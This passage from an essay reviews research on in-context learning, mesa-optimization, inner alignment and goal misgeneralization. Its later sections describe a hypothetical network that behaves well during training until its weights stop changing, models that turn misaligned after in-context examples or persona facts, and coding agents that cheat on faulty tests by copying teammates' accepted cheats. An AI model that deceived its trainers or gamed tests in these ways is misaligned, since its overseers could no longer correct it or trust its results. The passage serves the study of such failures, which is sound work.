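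The evidence from research has quickly become outdated. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where a model must explore unfamiliar visual environments. It is no longer plausible that models fail whenever they face something unfamiliar, although solving an open problem isn't the same as inventing a conceptual framework.

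The mathematical results are less informative about learning from context alone. A proof can be new because it combines known ideas in a new way, and a model trained on much of published mathematics has many ideas to combine. Byrnes similarly argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do a day's work on an unfamiliar project without learning anything fundamentally new. Reinforcement learning may also have put new techniques into a model's weights before the model started on the problem.

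A proof would count against Byrnes if the model that wrote it developed new concepts while its weights were fixed, then used them to develop more. Some long AI-written proofs may well meet this condition, but we can't establish that by checking whether they are correct.

### New facts in familiar terms

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CL-bench to test whether models can use knowledge that appears only in their context. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a new programming language, and 1,899 tasks based on them. A model that didn't receive the contexts solved under 1% of the tasks. Ten leading models that did receive them solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was lowest, at 11.8%, on tasks that involved finding laws in experimental data or working in a simulated environment.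 Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high, which gave it more serial steps, improved its score by only 2.5 points.

The strict scoring makes the models look worse at learning than they are. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on the experts' list, which averages about 17 items. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each requirement would solve only about 43% of the tasks. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the requirements but solved 22.55% of the tasks. They classified 55% of the requirements as local rules about how to answer, such as the exact wording of a warning, and only 23% as content.

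Zhong and colleagues then had the model, GPT-5.1, list the local rules in its context before answering, and check and correct its answer against the list. This raised its score to 28.1%, which *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still gave as the best reported result in October 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.1, so the score is a poor guide to current ability.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty text games with hidden rules that are new or contrary to common sense, and tested newer models on them. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, and hard work doesn't. Agents with frozen weights played each game five or ten times. The table shows how much two models improved between their first and last few attempts, on a normalised scale, depending on what they could carry over from one attempt to the next.

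| What the agent kept between attempts | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier attempts | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons written after each attempt | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| A prompt and helper program, revised after each attempt | +1.8 | +9.4 |
| Its experience, with tools for reviewing it and doing calculations | +17.1 | +21.3 |

The first row is a control, which shows that the models didn't improve without their earlier experience. With the tools in the last row, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23.0 points and GPT-6 Astra 23.8. Claude Opus 5.5 peaked at 80.1 points, below the best human players' 84.3, but its average over all attempts was higher than theirs. The human figures are biased upward because the researchers chose the players with the highest peaks.

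The experiment is also relevant to whether models can build on their own notes. In a game about making gems, an agent using Claude Opus 5 saw one combination of ingredients fail and added a rule to its prompt to avoid many others. One of those would have worked. Complete records keep the evidence needed to correct such a mistake, which a summary may lose. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the highest-ranked system likewise relied on plain in-context learning, and the same model did worse with a notepad. However, complete records eventually outgrow the context, so an agent that works for long enough has to summarise or discard something.

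Managing the context well can keep an agent productive for longer. In *Context Language Models* (2026), agents that managed their context kept improving software projects for twelve hours, while the basic version stopped making progress within two. But some of that progress is stored in the software, which can keep improving even if the agent doesn't.

CL-bench and the games provide good evidence that frozen models can acquire knowledge that outer training didn't store. But the new facts mostly rely on concepts the models had already learned in training. The invented legal system relies on the concept of a court, and the lunch rule on those of lunch, theft and promotion. To learn linear algebra this way, a model would have to learn concepts that depend on other concepts it had only just learned.

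### When to consider a richer set of rules

A learner that builds new knowledge must also detect when its current hypotheses are inadequate. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Each of sixteen positions in a row has a label of 0 or 1, and the learner sees some of these labels, with occasional errors. At first it considers only threshold rules, which give a 1 to every position from some point onwards. It can also consider interval rules, under which the 1s stop again at a later position, but it incurs a penalty for doing so.

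Suppose the labels fit a threshold at position 4, except for two zeros at position 15. The zeros could be errors, or position 15 could be an exception, which the learner can record with a smaller penalty. Or the ones might run only from 4 to 14, in which case position 16 should also be 0.

The right decision depends on more than which explanation is likeliest. Let p be the probability that the richer family is needed and H the number of predictions still to come. Considering the richer family saves Δ per prediction if it is needed, wastes δ per prediction if it isn't, and costs c. Compared with never expanding, its value is

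H[pΔ − (1 − p)δ] − c

With p = 0.7, Δ = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and c = 4, this is −2.05 for ten more predictions and +1.85 for thirty. The learner should therefore expand if it has thirty predictions left to make but not if it has ten, although the evidence is the same. Except at the lowest values of c, the richer family becomes the more likely explanation well before expanding to it is worthwhile.

Li, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to maximise the total score, without giving them the probabilities or the correct decisions. The transformers learned almost exactly the right boundary, but pretrained language models with seven or eight billion weights did not. The language models' predictions changed when the threshold rule failed, yet their decision about whether to expand stayed the same whatever the history. When the prompt stated the gain from expanding, they weighed it correctly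 against the price and the time left only when they reasoned at length first. Without this information, only one model finished its reasoning, and it couldn't estimate the gain.

This shows that a transformer can learn when to look further, and that ordinary language training doesn't guarantee the ability. But the small transformers were trained on these same decisions, and the language models were far smaller than the leading ones. The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of inventing a concept, because the interval rules were supplied and the learner only had to decide whether they were worth using.

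### Whether a broad enough prior removes the limit

The exact solution to that problem assigns probabilities to the interval rules from the start, so they aren't new to the ideal statistician, although using them takes the learner a lot of resources. This raises the question of whether a posterior predictive, which averages over hypotheses, can ever involve a new idea.

Conditioning reweights existing hypotheses but can't add new ones. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. The revision does not explain how the person came to have the concept of green.

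One reply is that a learner can have a prior over priors. After seeing that the members of each of several bird species share a colour, it can expect the rest of a new species to match the first specimen it sees. Wu accepts that this is real learning but points out that the learner could already represent birds, species and colours.

We can go further and use a prior that gives some probability to every rule that a computer program could express. The prior then already includes a program for any new concept that helps with prediction. If a rule takes 100 bits to write down and has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the ideal forecaster's extra loss from not knowing it in advance is at most 100 bits. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of that length, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. A broad enough prior therefore removes the limit only for a learner with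 unlimited computing power. Byrnes's ideal imitator could identify the deep Q-network's code, but a real transformer probably couldn't search through enough programs to find it.

Earlier discoveries change which hypotheses a learner with limited computing power can reach. Suppose that programs consist of ten kinds of instruction and the correct rule is twelve instructions long, which makes it one of 10¹² programs of that length. Suppose also that the learner solved an earlier task with a six-instruction program, which it found among a million candidates and named A. If the new rule is A followed by A, it is one of only 121 two-step programs that use the ten old instructions and A. The set of possible programs hasn't changed, but a rule that was very hard to find is now easy to find. It is reasonable to call this building new knowledge, even though an ideal forecaster would only be conditioning.

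A frozen network could store the definition of A in its context. Storing it would help if the network could use A almost as easily as the instructions it learned in training, and could then define B in terms of A, and C in terms of B. But each new definition may give the network more to unpack in a single pass, unless it can write a shortcut that replaces the earlier definitions. Byrnes expects frozen models to fail at this for a subject as deep as linear algebra, and existing benchmarks don't test chains of definitions that long.

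## When an adapting network counts as an optimizer with its own objective

The sixth criterion is whether a network represents an objective of its own and selects its outputs by how well they serve that objective. Inner alignment depends on this criterion, which a network could fail while meeting the other five. A frozen network that could work out eigenvectors from matrices would be an impressive learner, but it wouldn't need an objective of its own to do so.

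### Two objectives in one system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches for weights with a low training loss. So does a program that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best.

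When outer training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the system has two objectives. Outer training scores the network on the base objective, such as total reward, while the network scores its own options on the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever outer training found that worked on the training tasks. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want.

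According to *Mesa-Optimization*, a forum's reference page, earlier writers spoke of "inner optimizers" or "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the second term because it makes people think of a creature inside the network, when a mesa-optimizer is just a network that runs a particular kind of algorithm.

To show how the two objectives can differ, they imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in training mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might still go to the doors, or it might navigate skilfully to the red objects. They worry most about a network that understands its training well enough to behave as the base objective requires until it expects no more changes to its weights.

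Their definition depends on how a system works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search, so the optimizer is the person who designed it. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Hubinger said that optimization is notoriously hard to define and that the group had chosen a "very mechanistic" definition.

For example, one noughts and crosses program might look ahead through every possible continuation and pick the move with the best outcome, while another looks up the same moves in a stored table. The two programs play identically, but under this definition only the first is an optimizer, because it searches through the possible moves to choose one.

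Hubinger and colleagues have a separate term, the behavioural objective, for the goal that an observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Both programs have the behavioural objective of winning. Even a bottle cap has one, though it may be no more interesting than "behave like a bottle cap". Hubinger and colleagues focus on search because they assume that it gives a system enough structure to pursue a coherent goal. They concede in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and most of the later disagreement concerns that possibility.

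### Adapting, learning, searching and pursuing a goal

The debate about frozen networks often runs together four properties. A system adapts if its behaviour depends on what it has seen, and learns if it gets better at a task with experience. It searches if it compares options by some score. It pursues a goal if it steers events towards a result. Simple systems can have some of these properties without the others:

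| System | Adapts | Learns | Searches | Pursues a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with separate on and off temperatures | Yes | No | No | Yes, a simple one |
| Forecaster that counts heads and tails | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Program that prints the shortest route on a map | No | No | Yes | No |
| Noughts-and-crosses program that looks ahead | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The route program is an optimizer under the 2019 definition because it calculates the lengths of routes and compares them. But it doesn't act to shorten the driver's journey, and the printed route stays the same if the driver takes a wrong turn. "Objective" can therefore mean either a score for ranking options or a result that a system brings about. Most worries about mesa-optimizers concern systems that have both.

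The last two rows also show that a system can search without learning. A network could be a mesa-optimizer even if it never improved at anything while it ran, so finding no in-context learning doesn't rule out mesa-optimization.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a trained network that may be an example. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The whole board is visible, so the network has no hidden payout rate to discover, but it can still use extra thinking time. The paper reports that the network's activations represent complete sequences of future moves, and that these plans help cause its actions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that on an unusually large board, the network couldn't extend its plans beyond 10 to 15 squares.

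This is much better evidence of planning than a rising reward curve, because it comes from the activations. It still doesn't settle whether the network is a mesa-optimizer, since a network could build a plan one square at a time without using a represented objective to score it against other plans.

Hubinger and colleagues also have a theoretical argument for expecting search when training tasks are varied. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose that outer training can do P bits of work in an environment with N kinds of task, and that each kind needs a completely different policy. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of work by itself on each task. Outer training divides what is left among the tasks, so each task gets a total of

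(P − f(x))/N + x

If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best value of x is N/2. With ten tasks, x is 5 and the total is 1,002.5 bits, barely more than the 1,000 bits without any optimization by the network itself. With a hundred tasks, x is 50 and the total is 125 bits, compared with 100 bits without the network's own optimization.

The assumption that each task needs a different policy is strong. Pairs of slot machines don't satisfy it, because a single rule for counting wins and losses does well on every pair. Training on varied tasks may therefore favour a network that does more computation while it runs, but that computation could be learning without any search.

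### Selection and control

Demski objected to the 2019 definition because "optimization" covers two different things, which *Selection vs Control* calls selection and control. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep only the best. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, works this way, and its bad early attempts don't matter as long as the final answer is good.

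A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten paths and keep the best, so it has to use its sensors to correct its course as it flies. A control process doesn't have to represent its goal internally. Demski gives the example of plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without storing a target anywhere.

A guided missile that steers by a formula isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition, even if it has a simple model of the world that tracks its target's position. A chess program combines the two processes. It is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. Demski thought systems start to resemble agents somewhere before that point.

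In Demski's view, choosing between slot machines is also a control problem, because every trial pull affects the reward the agent actually receives. This is true even though the machines don't change, which makes the task resemble a search for the best one. The frozen agents trained by Wang and colleagues are therefore controllers, whether or not they search.

Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control precise. One was that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Natural selection is a counterexample, since it happens live and never reaches a final result. Demski was still somewhat confused about the distinction at the end of the essay.

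One reader proposed dividing optimization into internal search and success at pushing the world towards a result, and thought that any system that searches internally must also succeed in the world. Another replied that how well a search works depends on the system's model of the world. For example, a route program with an old map can search perfectly and still send a driver to a bridge that no longer exists.

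### Models that search, control or learn

In the 2020 dispute over meta-RL, Demski applied these ideas to trained networks and described three kinds. A mesa-searcher compares options internally, as the 2019 definition requires. A mesa-controller steers towards a goal without comparing options, perhaps by following simple rules. A mesa-learner contains a general-purpose learning algorithm.

Demski saw that mesa-searchers might be the most dangerous, because a network that searches using a model of the world could include its own training in that model and plan around it. A mesa-controller seems less worrying because it doesn't plan this way, but it could still steer powerfully towards the wrong result. A compact network might reproduce a searching agent's choices without doing any search, and Demski considered such a network just as concerning as the agent it copied.

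Demski worried more about an inner reinforcement learner than about an ordinary controller, even if the learner didn't search. A thermostat has fixed responses, but a reinforcement learner can adapt to unfamiliar situations and find clever behaviour that outer training never produced. If the learner is also model-based, it can to some extent represent people and its own training, the ability that makes mesa-searchers dangerous.

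Demski suggested two reasons why training might produce such a learner. The more likely one was that the outer algorithm learns too slowly, or doesn't adjust its learning rate to the situation. The other was that rewards might be so rare that an inner learner would benefit from its own reward function. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for leaving a large maze. An inner learner that treated each new corridor as a small success would get feedback much sooner. But in a building with endless corridors and a nearby exit, it might keep exploring and never leave.

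The experiments by Wang and colleagues give no sign of such a private reward function. Their agents received the real reward as an input even after training, so they never had to work out what counted as success. Demski first described the results as significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common in existing systems, but later added a note calling the evidence small.

Hubinger and colleagues had already written in 2019 that this kind of meta-RL research seemed the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. Shah's reply, that a frozen agent's improvement is almost no evidence of search, also applies to Demski's worry about learners that don't search. An agent that only counts wins and losses also learns, but it can find clever strategies only for slot machines. Demski's argument needs an inner learner that works well outside its training tasks, and a reward curve on familiar tasks can't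 show that an agent has one.

### Wrong goals without an inner search

Shah also doubted that a network needs any special inner structure to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

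In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze. When they put it in mazes with a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always went to the star. In the published version, they trained it on a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the line blocked the way. The agent had no memory from one step to the next, so it wasn't learning as it moved through the maze.

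Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler maze to find out why. The agents receive each picture as separate red, green and blue brightness values, and yellow is bright in both red and green. Against a black background, an agent can find a yellow line from either value. An agent that uses only the green values will go to a yellow gem and can't detect a red line.

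Chance determined which values an agent used. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered their agents a red line and a green line, roughly half preferred each, although the training runs differed only in their random seed. This preference accounted for about half of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The original agent's apparent goal of reaching yellow things may therefore have been closer to "go where one kind of pixel is bright", though the first test alone gave no reason to describe it this way.

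In their best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

This agent's network had two outputs, its next action and an estimate of its future reward. The estimate was highest beside the end wall, which could suggest that the network's objective was to reach the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, even though its estimate of future reward fell once it was past the wall. A quantity that looks like an objective may therefore have little to do with how a network chooses its actions.

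They also tried to detect goals statistically, by comparing how well two descriptions predict an agent's path. One describes the agent as heading for some goal, and the other as following a fixed set of reactions. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-seeking when it went to its goal's old position, and 0.07 for an agent that got lost after its starting position changed. The method uses only behaviour, so it measures the behavioural objective and can't detect a mesa-objective.

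Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can happen without it. Mesa-optimization can also happen without goal misgeneralization. A mesa-optimizer with the correct objective could still pursue it by bad means, for example by making predictions that come true because people believe them.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the problem by behaviour alone. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing some task well. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. To count as a case of goal misgeneralization, the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes agents that break down.

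One example from Shah and colleagues involves an agent that does adapt. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with each episode, and during training an expert partner always showed it the right order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed this partner and was penalized repeatedly. It received the penalties as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore. Training had not required it to use that information, because the expert was never wrong.

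The agent had learned to get the order from its partner, and this ability made it do worse than an agent that stood still. A fixed habit of following would be enough to explain the failure, without supposing that the agent searched through plans or stored a goal such as "follow the partner".

These experiments support Shah's claim that harmful goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a mesa-optimizer. Inner structure still matters, because different structures fail differently in new situations. If a new wall separates an agent from its partner, an agent with a simple following habit may get stuck, while one that searches for ways to reach its partner will look for a route round the wall. Improving the searching agent's model of the world will make it better at finding a route.

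*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if an agent plans with a wrong reward model, a better model of the world can make goal misgeneralization worse. The paper uses the term "internally-represented goals", which includes both explicit reward models and less obvious representations that play the same role. This covers more than the 2019 definition, but still requires a representation inside the network that behaviour alone may not reveal.

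### When the agent has to infer its reward

In *What is inner alignment?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike frames inner alignment as a question about meta-RL. He takes the usual set-up, in which outer training produces an agent that adapts to new tasks, and removes the reward from the agent's inputs, so the agent has to infer from its other observations how well it is doing. Outer training still uses the true reward to adjust the weights, so the agent can succeed only if its behaviour reflects the reward function in some way. Leike calls this an implicit representation, and the agent is inner misaligned if its implicit reward function is wrong on the tasks it meets after training.

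Leike's simplest example is a set of slot machines that return an observation o instead of a payout. The true reward is f(o), which the agent never sees. Suppose that each machine always shows the same number, that these numbers lie between 0 and 5 during training, and that

f(o) = o(10 − o)

Over this range, the reward rises steadily from 0 to 25. An agent that tries both machines once and then stays with the one that showed the higher number always ends up on the better machine. Outer training creates no pressure to change this strategy, although the agent's implicit reward function, "more is better", isn't the true one.

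After training, the agent sees numbers up to 10. Machine A shows 5, which is worth 25, and machine B shows 9, which is worth 9. The agent tries each machine once and then plays B for the remaining 98 of its 100 pulls. It earns 25 + 99 × 9 = 916. An agent that adapts equally quickly but uses the true function earns 9 + 99 × 25 = 2,484. Choosing at random earns about 1,700, so the first agent would have done better if it hadn't adapted.

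The agent's implicit reward function is harder to identify. An agent that valued o² would make the same choices between these machines as one that valued o, and so would an agent with a fixed rule of staying with the higher number. Machines with random outputs can distinguish the first two agents. If one machine always shows 3 and another shows 0 or 5 with equal probability, the averages of o are 3 and 2.5, while the averages of o² are 9 and 12.5, so the agent that valued o would choose the first machine and the agent that valued o² would choose the second. Outer training on such machines would penalise the agent that valued o², because the true function also favours the steady 3, but it would still give no information about numbers above 5.

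This makes Leike's definition broader than the 2019 one, at least as his example applies it. The agent only needs to behave as if some reward function guided it. Leike presents inner alignment as a problem about learned optimizers, but an agent with the fixed rule would still count as misaligned even though it doesn't search.

Leike thought the best experimental example of inner misalignment so far was the maze agent that preferred the yellow star to the red gem, assuming its designers wanted gems. He granted that the agent could not determine whether colour or shape was supposed to matter. The example also fits his set-up imperfectly, because the agent has no memory and so can't use one attempt to learn what earns reward in the next. The agent that followed its partner does adapt during a task, but it could observe its reward.

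Leike extends the idea to language models, which have to infer from a prompt what someone wants. Shah and colleagues give an example with Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. They showed it ten worked dialogues about sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asks for the missing values before it answers. When the next sum was 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was before giving the answer. It had apparently inferred that asking a question was part of the task.

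Leike proposes retraining the agent on the new tasks with a reward function its designers trust. In the slot-machine example, this means noticing that numbers above 5 have appeared and adjusting the weights until the agent prefers 5 to 9. The designers also need a way to prevent serious damage before retraining is complete. The agent's behaviour can change which tasks it meets, which makes it harder for the designers to keep up.

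Retraining on new tasks would probably work for an agent that has simply learned the wrong function. It is less reassuring for the network Hubinger and colleagues feared most, which would behave well during retraining because it expected bad behaviour to lead to changes in its weights. Its good behaviour on the new tasks wouldn't show that retraining had fixed its objective.

### Whether an inner least-squares loss counts

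In machine learning, "mesa-optimization" often refers to something much milder than a network pursuing its own objective. The 2023 study of transformers uses the word for the way they fit a matrix to the sequence they are reading. The name MesaNet uses the same label for a network in which von Oswald and colleagues built a least-squares solver into each main layer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses "mesa-optimization" only for a learned optimizer whose objective differs from the training objective. This is narrower than the 2019 definition, which also covers learned optimizers whose objective matches the training objective.

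A transformer that fits a matrix to its context may meet a literal reading of the 2019 definition. The options are the possible matrices, the score is the squared error, and each layer moves to a matrix with a lower error. But it is unclear whether the network explicitly represents that score, as the definition requires. One objection is that the layers contain the arithmetic for reducing one particular error, with no separate objective that we could replace.

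Suppose three examples have the same input and the labels 1, 2 and 9. The prediction with the smallest total squared error is their average, 4. The prediction with the smallest total absolute error is the middle value, 2. A general optimizer could switch from 4 to 2 if we gave it the second objective. A layer that adds the labels and divides by three can't do this, and it isn't obvious that computing an average involves any search.

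But it is hard to say how easily an objective must be replaceable before it counts as explicit. A network might switch between three kinds of error depending on its prompt, or researchers might be able to change the error by editing one weight. The 2019 definition doesn't settle whether either would be enough. On the experimental side, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) cautions that it is unclear whether results about algorithms in simplified settings apply to standard transformers trained in the usual way.

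Even if the process counts as optimization, its objective isn't the kind that alignment researchers worry about. The network varies the entries of a matrix and scores them against data it has already received. The effects of its predictions can't change those scores, so influencing people or keeping its weights from changing wouldn't lower the inner loss. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about objectives and search procedures that extend to the real world.

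A network that minimises squared error internally can still have the wrong objective. If the label 9 was a recording mistake, 4 is a poor forecast, and a network that always minimised squared error would keep making poor forecasts when new data contained similar mistakes. Ordinary testing can find these. A network that scored its forecasts by what happened after people read them would be much more dangerous, because it could improve its score by changing what people did.

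The regression experiments weaken one argument against mesa-optimizers, that gradient descent would never find something as elaborate as an inner optimization process. Small transformers seem to learn at least a simple one when their training tasks reward it. These tasks never rewarded choosing outputs for their effects on the world, so the experiments don't show whether training would also produce a network that does this.

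## Misaligned behaviour acquired within a context

Language models with frozen weights sometimes behave much worse after reading certain contexts, even on questions unrelated to the context. This could be task recognition, in which the context triggers behaviour the model had already learned in training. The model might instead have learned a new goal from the context, which would be more worrying because developers couldn't have looked for that goal before release.

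### Bad examples in a prompt

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of data. Earlier work found that fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested whether examples in a prompt can do the same. They gave narrow examples to models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) and then asked unrelated, harmless questions. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect.

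Afonin and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to continue in the manner of its context. Telling the models to put safety first lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and telling them to put the context first raised it. This is consistent with recognition, because the models could still produce safe answers and the instruction changed how often they did. But an instruction might also override a goal that a model had just learned.

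### Harmless facts about a harmful person

If the examples themselves show bad behaviour, it is hard to tell how much of a model's bad behaviour comes from them and how much from its training. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using harmless facts about Adolf Hitler. The facts were written as questions and answers about things like his favourite music and daily habits, and no single fact identified him.

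The researchers put up to 32 of these facts in Llama 3.3 70B's context, then asked it five questions about its identity and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, and another model graded the answers. With about six facts, Llama identified itself as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it nearly always did. Its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of which had little to do with Hitler's views, the score fell from about 91 to about 74.

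This is a clear case of recognition. You can't tell from a person's taste in music how they would rule the world, so the model must have learned Hitler's views in training. A follow-up by Kim, Berczi and Ududec with nine personas and thirteen models supports this. Models given facts about harmless figures fully adopted the persona with almost no misalignment, while those given facts about harmful figures gave misaligned answers up to 80% of the time.

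Berczi and colleagues also tried three datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, from earlier research on fine-tuning. Even 90 examples from these datasets left the persona essentially unchanged. The researchers think the method works only if the facts point to a character who is well represented in the training data.

The models may be doing little more than playing a role. A reader who tried to repeat the experiment found that some of Llama's outputs included remarks that someone seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that personas induced through the context are "largely role-play".

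Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for signs of this inside the network by training probes to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Prompts and in-context examples could make a model speak as a historical figure, but they changed its internal representation of truth very little. But in a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to be misaligned, false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 28% of the way from the false end of the probe's scale to the true end. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may measure something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief itself.

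Behaviour also differs between models given in-context examples and models that are fine-tuned. In a later set of tests called Personascope, Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 in-context examples that led it to introduce itself as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. It refused to help when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, but versions fine-tuned to be Voldemort gave advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed when given the in-context examples.

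### A formula for the change

The change of persona is sudden. A few facts have little effect, and a few more produce an almost complete switch. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain such curves by treating a persona as a hypothesis that gains or loses probability. If p is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, their formula is

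log(p/(1 − p)) = b + am + γN¹⁻ᵅ

The left side is the log odds of the persona. Each term on the right adds to it:

- b is the log odds before the model has seen any examples. It is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts.
- N is the number of examples that fit the persona, and γ sets how much evidence they provide. If α is between 0 and 1, each further example counts for less.
- m is the strength of any activation steering, a technique in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to push it towards a behaviour. The constant a sets how much a given push matters.

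Suppose that b is −6, γ is 2, α is ½, and there is no steering. The log odds are then −6 + 2√N:

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 2 | 88% |
| 25 | 4 | 98% |

The evidence builds up gradually, but the probability rises fastest around the crossover at nine examples. Steering moves the crossover. If am is 2, the log odds reach zero after four examples instead of nine.

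Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model up to 128 examples answered as, for instance, a psychopath would answer them, then asked whether it would make various statements. They fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and used them to predict the model's average behaviour at others. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.98. Berczi and colleagues found that the formula also fitted their Hitler curves well.

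The formula has the same form as the one Wurgaft and colleagues used for memorising and generalising during training, with examples in place of training steps. It treats the persona as a concept that training has already stored, so it describes recognition. But a good fit isn't evidence that the model recognised the persona, because Bigelow and colleagues found a similar curve, with a sudden switch, when the model had to learn a new meaning for the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

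### Cheating that spreads between agents

The persona experiments consist of questions and answers, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that write and test code. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

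Most experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

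The agents may have learned a method from the record, since a teammate's cheat was the only code in it that passed. They may also have taken the label as permission. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied it when the record marked it as accepted, and 68% still copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. So the label affected how many agents copied the cheat, but most did so even without approval.

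Vaid also tested agents that had no cheat to copy. When lone agents read a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams with an empty record and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The model could therefore already cheat without an example, and one sentence about the grading greatly changed how often it did.

This looks more like recognising a kind of situation than learning a new goal. The agents' goal might not have changed, since an agent that always aimed to get its work accepted would cheat more once it knew how acceptance worked. Such an agent would be inner misaligned in Leike's sense, because the reward function implicit in its behaviour would be wrong whenever the grading was faulty.

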